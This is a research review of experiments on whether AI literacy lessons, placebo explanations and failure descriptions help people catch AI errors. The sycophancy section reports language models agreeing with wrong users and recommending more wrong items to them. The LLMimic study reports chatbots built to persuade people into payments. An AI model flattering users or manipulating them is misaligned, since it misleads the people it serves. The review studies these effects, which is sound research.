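Explanations often differ in length as well as content. Rismani and colleagues showed a 3:58-minute video to people who learned only how to use the writing assistant and an 8:54-minute video to people who also learned how it works. They considered the difference appropriate because explaining more takes longer. But the extra length could have affected the results by boring people or by giving them the impression that the developers had been thorough. Researchers can avoid this by adding neutral material to the shorter version, such as the history of the product.

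Teaching participants about an AI system's failures also gives them a reason to expect errors, which the control group lacks. Giving both groups the same general warning about errors makes the comparison fairer.

People may also learn things that are irrelevant to the seeded errors. A lesson that has no effect on how many of those errors they catch might still help them catch others.

Researchers can check for hints and irrelevance by seeding two kinds of error. In the court example, some summaries would leave out an exception, an error the lesson covers, and others would give a wrong date, an error it doesn't cover. If the lesson helps lawyers catch only the missing exceptions, they are probably using what they learned. If it helps equally with both, it has probably just made them more careful. If they catch fewer wrong dates than the control group, the lesson may have drawn their attention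 away from dates.

Participants can also be alerted by a quiz. The control group learns from a prediction test that the system sometimes fails, and the questions may suggest where. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) describes a survey design that could help, in which researchers measure the mediator in one random group and the outcome in another. Some lawyers would take only the prediction test, and others would do only the review. Researchers would still learn how the lesson affects prediction and review, but they couldn't tell whether the lawyers who predicted best also caught the most errors. They could also give the test to a random half of the reviewers to find out whether it changes their behavior.

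### Placebo explanations

People may respond to getting an explanation, whatever it contains. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copy machine if he or she could go first. When the favor was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason and 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% agreed when the only reason given was that the researcher had to make copies.

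Eiband, Buschek and colleagues looked for a similar effect with a nutrition app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody chose the salad in the group that got no explanations. Four people chose it in the group that got real explanations, and four in the group that got placebo explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". These groups are too small to support firm conclusions. Eiband and colleagues argue that future studies should include a placebo group, so that researchers can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of getting one at all.

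In the court example, a third group of lawyers could watch a video that is as long and as confident as the lesson but teaches nothing useful. Suppose they catch 40% of the errors, compared with 50% for lawyers who see no video and 46% for those who see the real lesson. Then exposure to a lesson lowers the share of errors caught by 10 percentage points, and its content raises it by 6. These are the same numbers as in the mediation analysis, but researchers no longer have to assume that the 0.3 is causal, only that the two videos differ solely in what they teach. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes how the equivalent assumption can fail in drug trials, where side effects may reveal who got the real drug. Similarly, lawyers may notice that the placebo video teaches them nothing, or the real lesson may raise their confidence more.

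One experiment shows how much the choice of control group matters. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had about 100 online workers practice chess puzzles with move recommendations and then solve new puzzles alone. Real explanations named the tactic behind a move, while placebo explanations were statements like "This move is the most advantageous." The placebo group had the highest average score in practice, but its average fell by 21% in the test, while the average with real explanations rose by 2%. The groups' ratings of the system did not differ significantly, so a survey would not have revealed this difference in performance.

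In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the same researchers had 189 people learn to choose the best age to claim Social Security, the US public pension. On new cases, people who had received real explanations made smaller errors than the placebo group, although both groups were equally satisfied. However, their errors did not differ significantly from those of people who had received no explanation (*p* = 0.07). Both experiments measured whether people had learned to do a task themselves, not whether they could catch an AI system's errors.

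Placebo explanations can also do harm, which makes the real explanation look better than it is. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues) found that fewer people followed an AI system when it gave plausible but bogus explanations for predictions about Eurovision songs than when it gave no explanation. Experiments therefore need a group with no explanation as well as a placebo group.

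### How many participants an experiment needs

Researchers often express the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level (80% power), they need roughly

*n* = 16 / *d*²

people in each group. An effect of *d* = 0.5, which psychologists conventionally call medium, requires about 64 people per group. An effect of 0.2 requires almost 400. Adding a placebo group and a group with no explanation increases the total accordingly.

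Rismani and colleagues based their sample size of 24 people per group on an eight-person pilot study, which suggested an effect of 0.83. In the pilot, people who had learned how the assistant worked accepted fewer faulty suggestions, but in the main experiment they tended to accept more. With 24 people per group, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 is only about 40%. An observed effect must also be at least 0.58 to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.5, every significant result exaggerates it.

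Researchers can use fewer participants if they test each person's oversight both before and after the explanation. If scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the earlier score reduces the number of people needed by 36%, from 64 per group to about 41. But the earlier test may alert participants to errors.

Seeding more errors also helps, because a score based on a few errors depends heavily on luck. Suppose people's true detection rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a lesson raises the average by 10 points. With five errors per person, researchers need about 100 people per group to detect the improvement. With 20 errors they need about 50, but the session has to be longer or the system has to fail more often than it would in real use.

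## Does teaching people how an AI system works help them catch its errors?

People usually understand an AI system better after a lesson on how it works, but it is much less certain that they catch more of its errors. In the most direct test so far, people who had been taught let more errors through, although there are several possible explanations. The most encouraging result comes from a two-hour workshop that included practice, but the researchers did not assign students to it at random.

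### The case for teaching

A structural model, an understanding of how a system works, should help most when the system misbehaves, because someone who knows how it reached an answer can work out what went wrong. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tested whether ordinary users could acquire such a model quickly and benefit from it. They built AuPair, an internet radio that chose songs for its users. A listener started a station by naming an artist, then adjusted it by rating songs or entering kinds of music to prefer or avoid.

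All 62 participants had a 15-minute tutorial on how to use the radio. About half had another 15 minutes on how it chose songs. They learned, for example, that it measured how similar artists were by the words people write about them, and that it gave distinctive words more weight. This implies that a listener can steer a station better with a specific word such as "Merseybeat" than with "oldies".

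People who had the longer tutorial did better on a comprehension quiz, both immediately and after five days of using the radio. Neither group's average score changed significantly in between. But among people who had the shorter tutorial, average confidence in understanding the radio rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7. Using the radio made them feel that they understood it without teaching them how it worked, which is a good reason to give people lessons.

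The evidence that the lesson improved anything else is weaker. The two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with their playlists (*p* = 0.13). Kulesza and colleagues emphasize instead that people whose quiz scores rose most over the five days were more likely to find adjusting the radio worth the effort. But people who enjoyed adjusting the radio may have learned more from doing so. The study also had no errors to catch, because only the listener can say whether a song suits them.

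The longer tutorial may also have made people more confident with computers in general. Confidence rose for 22 of the 30 people who had it and for 16 of the 32 who did not, though the difference between the groups falls just short of being statistically significant. More confidence is useful to someone who is afraid to change a radio's settings, but it could be a disadvantage for someone who is supposed to check a system's work.

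### The writing assistant experiment

Rismani and colleagues tested error-catching directly in their cover letter experiment. They recruited people who used English every day but knew little about AI writing assistants, and randomly assigned 24 to each of two videos. Participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Whenever they pressed Tab, the assistant used GPT-3.5, an older language model, to suggest up to five ways to continue the letter. The researchers had the model rewrite two of every five suggestions to include one mistake each, such as a verb that did not agree with its subject.

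The functional video explained how to request suggestions and steer them with instructions. The structural video also explained that a language model produces a list of suggestions, that the assistant filters this list before showing it, and that the letter's text and the instructions affect what the model writes.

The structural video did teach people something. In a quiz, 79% of those who saw it knew that the assistant filters its suggestions, compared with 21% of the others. Five of the 24 people in the structural group agreed that the assistant "does not rely on AI", while nobody in the functional group did, but the researchers suspect that those five misread the question. None of the seven quiz questions was about when the suggestions might be wrong.

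The researchers expected the structural group to write letters with fewer errors. Instead, Grammarly, a program that checks writing, suggested more corrections per word for that group's letters (*d* = 0.67). If the letters varied about equally in both groups, this is roughly two extra corrections in a 300-word letter. The groups also differed in which suggestions they accepted:

| | Functional video | Structural video |
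|---|---|---|
| Requests for suggestions per 100 words | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Suggestions accepted per request | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Share of accepted suggestions with an error | 15% | 23% |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Rating for ease of use (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 4.38 |

Someone who chose suggestions at random would have picked a faulty one 40% of the time, so both groups clearly avoided errors. People in the functional group were about four times as likely to choose any given correct suggestion as any given faulty one, compared with a little over twice as likely in the structural group. The structural group was less selective, although it did not use the assistant much more overall.

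### Did the lesson make people trust the assistant too much?

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the structural video may have made the assistant seem competent, leading people to rely on it too much. Consistent with this, the structural group rated the assistant easier to use, although the difference was not significant after correcting for tests of five ratings. One person who had seen the structural video said the platform "works well and it's very functional".

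However, the survey did not ask about trust. Both groups noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes. On a five-point scale, average agreement that the suggestions were error-free was 2.13 in the structural group and 1.71 in the functional group. If participants trusted the assistant too much, they did so knowing that it made errors.

The content of the lesson may have falsely reassured them. Someone told that the assistant filters its suggestions could reasonably assume that the filter removes bad ones, but it removed only duplicates and blocked content. Language models also rarely make basic grammatical mistakes unless asked to, so people who understood the normal process had, if anything, less reason to expect bad grammar. The mistakes came from an extra step that the researchers added for the experiment and did not cover in the lesson.

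The lesson may also have drawn attention away from grammar. It covered how the wording of a letter or an instruction changes the suggestions, and a few people in the structural group wrote more detailed instructions than anyone else. The researchers suggest that this group may have focused on content instead. If so, this focus did not improve the content, since the two groups' letters got similar ratings for relevance, flow and tone. The structural video was also more than twice as long, so it may have tired people.

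Differences in English ability could explain part of the result. Sixteen of the 24 people in the functional group were native speakers, compared with ten in the structural group. Participants wrote about 60% of the text themselves, so Grammarly's count includes their own mistakes as well as the assistant's. The researchers adjusted for native language when they analyzed the accepted suggestions, but not when they analyzed the corrections to the letters. Without this adjustment, the groups differed significantly in the number of faulty suggestions accepted (*p* = 0.015) but not in their share (*p* = 0.08). With it, neither difference was significant (*p* = 0.07 and *p* = 0.13). Native language had no significant effect either, but the groups were too small for the analysis to separate the two influences well.

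Chance could also explain the result. The small pilot study had found the opposite pattern, with errors in 22% of the suggestions the functional group accepted and 11% of those the structural group accepted. With 24 people per group, an observed *d* of 0.67 is compatible with a true effect from about 0.1 to 1.25.

The researchers also used a one-sided test for the letters, which is appropriate only for a difference in the direction they predicted, but the observed difference was in the opposite direction. A two-sided test would give a *p*-value of about 0.025, so the result would still be significant. The comparisons of accepted suggestions are less reliable because they were exploratory and the researchers did not correct them for multiple testing.

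The experiment provides no evidence that this lesson helped, and it doesn't settle whether the lesson did harm. It is weaker evidence about lessons in general, because nothing in the video could have helped anyone recognize a misspelled word.

### A short text on how ChatGPT works and fails

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching users how AI systems work and what their limits are, partly because many users don't realize how the outputs can be flawed. Such teaching is often called AI literacy training, and it usually covers AI in general or a popular chatbot.

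Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson about ChatGPT on 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. The control group read a one-minute introduction to ChatGPT. The others spent about four minutes reading the same introduction and then the lesson. The lesson explained that ChatGPT predicts the next word, gave advice on writing prompts, and showed examples of invented facts and failed arithmetic. It also warned that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong.

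The students then solved eight math puzzles designed for seventh and eighth graders. With each puzzle they saw a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, which was wrong in four cases. They could use the answer, or reject it and choose from four others.

| | Control group | Lesson group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 44% | 51% |
| Right answers rejected | 19% | 37% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.73 | 0.37 |

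The last row is calculated from the group averages. Only the increase in rejected right answers was statistically significant (*p* = 0.025). Students also rejected slightly more wrong answers after the lesson, but the study was too small to measure this well, and the data are compatible with anything from 27 percentage points less over-reliance to 13 points more. This weakens Puppart and Aru's argument that the lesson probably didn't just put students off ChatGPT, because they would then have rejected more wrong answers too. The simplest reading is that the lesson made students more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

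The lesson warned that ChatGPT makes mistakes in math and logic, but every puzzle involved math or logic, so the warning couldn't help students tell which of the eight answers were wrong. Its tips included asking the same question several times and asking for the reasoning, which students couldn't do with screenshots. To find the errors, they had to check the math themselves, and many apparently could not. When they rejected a wrong answer, they chose the right one in only 22 of 69 cases, hardly better than guessing among four options.

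The researchers' exclusions may also have affected the comparison. They removed five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson, which took careless readers out of the lesson group but not the control group. Careless readers may be more likely to accept ChatGPT's answers, so the lesson group could have rejected more answers even if the lesson had no effect.

Puppart and Aru cite two studies in which other short texts worked better. A five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance in a study by Morrill and Noetel, and a warning about a specific weakness reduced over-reliance in a study by Chiang and Yin.

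### A workshop with practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer lesson, given to eighth and ninth graders at a French middle school. The two-hour workshop began with an explanation of how language models produce text and why they fail. Then, in small groups, students read a prompt, predicted whether it would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. This gave them practice at predicting failures, with immediate feedback.

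Two days later, the students solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information, which made a vague or incomplete answer likely. A control group that had not attended the workshop solved the same kinds of problems.

Workshop students rejected 49% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 33% in the control group. They also rejected slightly more of the complete ones (26% versus 21%). If they had only become more suspicious, they would have rejected about 39% of the incomplete prompts, based on the increase for complete ones. They therefore seem to have become somewhat better at telling the two apart, but the difference in sensitivity between the groups was not significant (0.53 versus 0.28, *p* = 0.15).

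The clearest change was that students who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time after using an incomplete prompt, compared with 28% in the control group. The workshop students' judgments of whether an answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete. This suggests better judgment, but the researchers didn't keep the conversations, so they couldn't check each judgment against the answer the student had seen. Students' own final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20 with the workshop and 10.3 without it.

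These comparisons are less reliable than those from a randomized experiment. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, and nobody measured the students' ability in science beforehand. A class with a better science teacher might have asked more follow-up questions even without the workshop. The statistical analysis also treated students as independent of their classmates, which makes the results look more certain than they are. In addition, 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were weaker or less motivated than the others, their absence raised the workshop group's average.

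### Playing the part of a language model

Practice can also focus on how a system works. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) created LLMimic, a 15-minute game in which players act as a language model in training. They predict the next word of a text, then imitate example answers, then choose which of two responses people prefer. After each choice, they see whether their score has improved. The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

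Participants then talked to a chatbot that, depending on their group, asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to get money for no particular reason, or promoted certain hotels. The payments were imaginary. Across all three situations, people who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (*p* = 0.045).

This is evidence that explaining how a system works can change how people respond to it. But the game also included examples of manipulation and showed how language models use emotional appeals, so it was partly a lesson in persuasion. The chatbot was also less successful in all three situations, including the appeal for charity. Refusing to donate is not a mistake in the way rejecting a right answer is, but the result resembles that of the Estonian students, who became more resistant to good and bad answers alike. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation,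 although they note that players thought the hotel chatbot was more truthful than other participants did.

### A lesson on sycophancy

A user can also introduce errors into an AI system's answers. Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which is known as sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by usefulness in a survival situation, discuss their ranking with GPT-4o and then submit a final version. The model recommended more wrong items to participants who had chosen more wrong items at first.

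After two such tasks, everyone watched a general video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other learned more about sycophancy and how to counter it, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism. Both groups then did two more tasks.

After the lesson on sycophancy, the odds that the model repeated a user's wrong item in the same position fell by about three quarters relative to the other group. However, the model was no less likely to include the wrong items somewhere in its ranking, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. In one comparison, the model's rankings had matched the sycophancy group's more closely before the lesson, so some of the later drop may have been a return to normal. Because both groups watched the general video, the experiment can't show whether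 that video had any effect.

### AI literacy and overconfidence

People who know more about AI may be worse at judging their own work with it. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, half of them with ChatGPT. People did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done, even though they could earn extra money for an accurate estimate. Those who considered themselves more AI literate overestimated the most. Most ChatGPT users sent one prompt per question, often just the question itself, and accepted the answer.

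Such overconfidence could make people check less, but the experiments don't show that lessons cause it. The researchers did not teach anyone about AI. They compared people who already differed, and a person with a high opinion of their own abilities may overrate both their knowledge of AI and their test score.

Other comparisons of this kind suggest the opposite. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Horowitz and Kahn in which people with more background knowledge of AI showed less over-reliance and less under-reliance. They also cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning were seven times as likely as those who knew it extremely well to choose a treatment that matched the AI system's recommendation.

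People's ratings of their own AI literacy may matter less than what they can do. In the study by Clerc and colleagues, students' answers to a questionnaire about AI had no relationship with their scores on the science problems. Playing LLMimic raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade, so the ratings do not explain why the game worked.

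### Why some lessons work better than others

The lessons differed in several ways at once:

| Study | Length of lesson | Practice with feedback | Lesson covered the problem tested | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | 9 minutes | No | No | Yes |
| Puppart and Aru | 4 minutes | No | In general terms | Yes, with uneven exclusions |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Two videos | No | Yes | Yes |
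| Fan and colleagues | 15 minutes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Clerc and colleagues | 2 hours | Yes | Yes | No |

Practice is the most promising explanation. The two lessons that included it had clearer effects on what people did than the others, which fits Bainbridge's view that people learn little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. But the workshop was also by far the longest lesson, and its exercises closely resembled the later test. Its students may have learned to handle incomplete prompts without becoming better at catching other kinds of error.

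A lesson probably has to be relevant to the errors people need to catch, since learning how suggestions are produced can't teach anyone to spot bad grammar. But relevance isn't enough. The Estonian students learned that ChatGPT makes mistakes in math, which gave them no way to tell its four wrong answers from its four right ones. To raise sensitivity, a lesson has to teach people what distinguishes wrong outputs from right ones, or how to check them.

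Knowing the task well may help people check an AI system's output more than knowing how AI works. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students who knew more about programming relied on an AI system's recommendations more appropriately (*r* = 0.37), apparently because they could evaluate the recommendations themselves. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the results from the math puzzles, where students who suspected an error often could not find the right answer.

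Differences in study quality could also explain much of the pattern. The most positive result comes from the only study without random assignment, while the two least favorable come from experiments with 48 and 36 people, which could easily have missed a moderate benefit. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to the same lesson with or without practice, keep the total time equal, and test everyone on both errors the lesson covers and errors it does not.

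## Does telling people where an AI system fails help them catch its errors?

Telling people where an AI system fails can help them catch its errors, mainly when they could easily find the right answer without the system. It can also lead them to rely more on the system's other outputs, which helps only if those outputs are mostly right.

A behavior description is a statement of how an AI system performs on a particular kind of case. People can use it to identify which outputs to distrust, which general lessons on AI rarely cover. Cabrera, Perer and Hong proposed such descriptions in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, partly because developers may know about a failure for years before they can fix it. A fix can require a lot of new data and can cause failures elsewhere.

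### Descriptions of known failures

Cabrera and colleagues gave each of 225 crowd workers one of three tasks: judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, sorting satellite images into ten categories, or identifying ten species of bird. They split the workers on each task into three groups of 25. The first group worked alone. The second saw answers from an AI system that the researchers described as 90% accurate. The third saw the same kind of answers, plus a description of the AI's behavior on 10 of the 30 cases, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The researchers excluded 16 people, most of them for failing an attention check.

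The researchers scripted the AI system's answers so that everyone saw the same number of errors:

| Cases | Number | Wrong answers | Description shown to the third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 20 | 1 | No |
| First difficult type | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Second difficult type | 5 | 4 | Yes |

In the bird task, the difficult types were two species of wren and two species of woodpecker. In the review task, they were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The system was right on 22 of the 30 cases (73%), well below the 90% that participants expected.

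Descriptions did not significantly raise overall accuracy in any of the three tasks compared with showing people only the AI system's answers. This comparison isolates the effect of the descriptions. People with descriptions were more accurate than people who worked alone, by about 14 percentage points in the review task and 8 in the bird task. In the satellite task, people were right about 90% of the time without help, and neither the AI system nor the descriptions made a significant difference.

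The best evidence that descriptions help people catch errors comes from woodpeckers, one of the six difficult types. People who saw only the AI system's answers did worse on woodpeckers than people who worked alone, because they accepted wrong answers they could have avoided. People who also saw descriptions did significantly better than those who saw only the answers. The descriptions made no significant difference on the other five types.

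Cabrera and colleagues do not report sensitivity, but their descriptions contained enough information to raise it a lot. Someone who knew nothing about birds could have rejected the ten answers that came with a description and accepted the rest. They would have caught seven of the eight errors and wrongly rejected three of the 22 right answers, for a sensitivity of about 2.2. People with descriptions were no less accurate on the 20 ordinary cases, so general suspicion can't easily explain the improvement on woodpeckers.

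Real developers seldom know about seven of every eight errors, and they can't always attach a description to the right cases automatically, as the researchers did. Participants didn't have to remember the system's weaknesses or recognize a difficult case, and they took no prediction test. The descriptions may therefore have worked as reminders without changing anyone's mental model. People seemed to need practice using the descriptions. Over the 30 cases, the accuracy of those who had them rose by about 18 points in the review task and 9 in the bird task.

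### More reliance on everything else

In the review task, the benefit came mostly from the 20 ordinary cases, where the AI system was right 95% of the time. The researchers had expected it to come from the difficult cases. On the ordinary cases, people were about 14 points more accurate with the system's answers than without them, and about 21 points more accurate if they also saw descriptions on other cases. The 7-point difference between the two groups was not significant, and in the satellite task it was about 1 point.

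Cabrera and colleagues suggest that descriptions make a system look more reliable by presenting its errors as confined to a few well-defined groups. Without a description, someone who sees the system misjudge several short reviews may start to doubt its answers on long ones too. Participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly, so any such effect appeared only in their decisions.

A similar effect did harm in much older experiments, reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003). Students looked at slides of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

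This was a shift in response bias toward accepting the aid's answers, with no sign of better sensitivity. Knowing why the aid makes errors can make them seem excusable without showing which answers are wrong. A student who learns, for example, that shadows can cause errors may forgive the aid's mistakes but still not know whether a shadow has caused one in a given answer.

Whether extra reliance is justified depends on how many of the failures people hear about. If participants in the bird task had seen descriptions for the wrens but not for the woodpeckers, someone who rejected only the answers with descriptions would have let through five errors instead of one. Seeing only some of the descriptions might also have led people to miss woodpecker errors they would otherwise have noticed, because they believed they already knew the system's weakness and stopped looking. An experiment could test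 this by describing one type of failure and leaving another for people to discover.

### When people cannot find the right answer

Descriptions didn't significantly help people with short or excited hotel reviews. People who judged reviews without the AI system were right only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Someone told that the system was usually wrong about short reviews could stop trusting its answer, but had little basis for choosing their own. By contrast, someone warned about woodpeckers can look at the picture again and see the answer. Cabrera and colleagues therefore argue that a description should suggest both whether and how to override an output.

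In principle, the review descriptions gave people enough information to correct many of the system's errors. A review is either genuine or fake, so if a system is wrong 80% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who reversed every answer that came with a description and accepted all the others would have been right on 26 of the 30 reviews, or 87%. But even people who saw the descriptions averaged below 73%, the score they would have got by accepting every answer. Reversing the answers would have meant trusting a percentage over their own reading of the review. A direct suggestion to choose the opposite label might have worked better.

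When there are more than two options, as in the Estonian students' math puzzles, rejecting a wrong answer reveals even less about the right one. But an overseer who can stop an output or pass it to an expert only has to notice that it may be wrong. Experiments that score people's final answers don't count errors that people notice but can't correct, so they may underestimate how much descriptions help people catch errors.

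He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, also used fake hotel reviews, but tried to teach people about the system's limits by having them debug it. The 234 participants judged ten reviews, worked through eight training reviews, and then judged ten more. For each of the 20 test reviews, they gave their own answer, saw the AI system's advice with the most influential words highlighted, and made a final decision. During training, most participants corrected the highlighting, said whether the advice was right, and got feedback. A control group judged the same eight reviews in the usual way, without feedback.

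The results supported none of the researchers' hypotheses. Among people who debugged the system, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. The most informative cases are those where the person's first answer differed from the advice:

| When the advice contradicted the person's first answer | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 64% | 61% |
| Right advice rejected | 62% | 70% |

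Before the training, people were about equally likely to reject right and wrong advice, so their sensitivity was close to zero. Afterwards they rejected more of the right advice and slightly less of the wrong advice. The training seems to have made people more reluctant to change their minds but not to have improved their judgment.

The choice of training cases may have contributed by making the system look worse than it was. The researchers wanted a balance of strengths and weaknesses, so they chose cases where the advice was right only half the time, compared with 80% of the time on the test reviews. However, people's estimates of the system's accuracy stayed at about 60% from before debugging to after it, when the true figure was 80%.

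The decline may also be unrelated to debugging. The changes in reliance did not differ significantly between participants who debugged and the control group, and participants may have been tired, since sessions lasted 51 minutes on average. The figures for wrong advice are also imprecise because only two of the ten pieces of advice in each batch were wrong.

### Teaching people to recognize failures

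When no label marks a difficult case, people have to recognize it themselves. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents a way to teach people to do this with a few examples.

Mozannar and colleagues assume that someone who meets a new question recalls similar examples and does what would have worked best there, giving more weight to closer matches. If no example is similar enough, the person falls back on their earlier beliefs about the system. An algorithm picks the examples one at a time, always choosing the one that would most reduce such a learner's mistakes. The researchers prove that if people learn this way, and never apply an example to cases where the opposite choice is better, the algorithm achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of the improvement possible with the best set of the same number of examples.

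Each example then becomes a short exercise:

1. The learner answers a question or leaves it to the AI system.
2. They see the right answer, the system's answer and which choice was better.
3. They see two contrasting examples that mark out the group of similar questions, along with words typical of the group.
4. They write a rule about when to rely on the system.

In the experiment, crowd workers answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The simulated AI system was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty people did nine of these exercises as a lesson and then answered 15 new questions, seven of which the system got right. They couldn't see the system's answers to the new questions, so they had to decide from the topic whether to use the system. Another 50 people had no lesson but could see each of the system's answers before deciding.

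| | Taught with examples | No lesson, answers visible |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (out of 100) | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions left to the system | 55% | 49% |
| Score on those questions | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| Score on questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |

The lesson helped about as much as seeing the answers. The taught group scored higher on questions they answered themselves, perhaps because they had learned when to rely on their own judgment. But Mozannar and colleagues point out that people who could see an answer they agreed with may have pressed the system's button to save effort. That would have moved easy questions from the last row of the table to the row above, which could explain both differences.

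Judging from group averages, the taught group used the system on about 60% of the questions the system got right and 51% of those it got wrong. This gives a sensitivity of only about 0.2, compared with about 0.6 for people who could see the answers and check them for mistakes. There was no comparison group without the lesson or the answers, so the experiment can't show whether the lesson raised sensitivity.

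Half of the taught group wrote the right kind of rule, such as that the system was bad at questions about soccer. They scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the others, although more careful workers may have done better on both the rules and the questions. Even with correct rules on the screen, people did not reliably use them to decide when to rely on the system. It was right on only about 53% of the questions they left to it, little better than the 47% they would have got by choosing those questions at random.

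In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) later taught people the rules directly, so that they wouldn't have to work them out themselves. A language model produced the rules by describing each group of cases in plain language. The researchers report that this can make people and AI systems more accurate together at detecting objects in images and answering questions.

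People can also learn to avoid questions that a system is likely to answer badly. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested short lessons on asking ChatGPT about health. The participants were 592 Australians who had used ChatGPT but had no university education. One group watched an animation of 3 minutes 40 seconds, another looked at seven images with the same messages, and a control group saw a guide to healthy eating. The lessons distinguished general questions, such as what gout is, from riskier requests for personal advice, such as whether a relative should take a particular drug for it.

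On a five-point scale, people's intention to ask the riskier questions averaged 2.42 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, compared with 3.12 in the control group. Their intention to ask general questions was about 3.9 in all three groups. The lessons made people more selective but also lowered their overall trust in ChatGPT.

However, the trial measured people's intentions rather than whether they caught errors, and Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that intentions may not carry over to behavior. Participants never saw an answer from ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether sensitivity or response bias changed. The researchers also tested participants on the same distinction the lessons had just taught.

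### "80% correct" or "20% wrong"

The simplest warning is a figure for how often the system is wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether the wording matters. In the first experiment, 175 students played doctors diagnosing a fictional disease from images of tissue. The rule was easy, since a sample was positive if it had more cells of one color than the other. An AI system recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on ten of them, always the ones with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

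Some students read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and others got no figure. Two later experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, replaced the figures with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In these experiments, the system instead failed on samples with 60% dark cells. The table compares the samples the system got wrong with samples with the opposite color balance, which it got right. Sensitivity is calculated from the group averages.

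| Experiment | Message | Errors when the system was wrong | Errors when it was right | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 5% | 2.2 |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 2.4 |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 2.6 |
| 2 | None | 30% | 6% | 2.1 |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 6% | 2.5 |
| 3 | None | 35% | 3% | 2.3 |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 5% | 2.1 |

In Vicente and Matute's study, students who read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than students who got no figure, but only in the second half of the task. The difference between this wording and the one that stated accuracy was not significant. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasize the risk of error than the accuracy, which is a stronger claim than their data support.

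In the first two experiments, people who received a warning followed less of the wrong advice and rejected little or no more of the right advice, so the warning did more than make them generally suspicious. None of the messages said where the system failed, but anyone who looked closely at a sample could see the answer. In a task like this, a warning can help people tell right advice from wrong just by prompting them to look. It would do little for someone judging hotel reviews, where looking closely doesn't reveal the answer.

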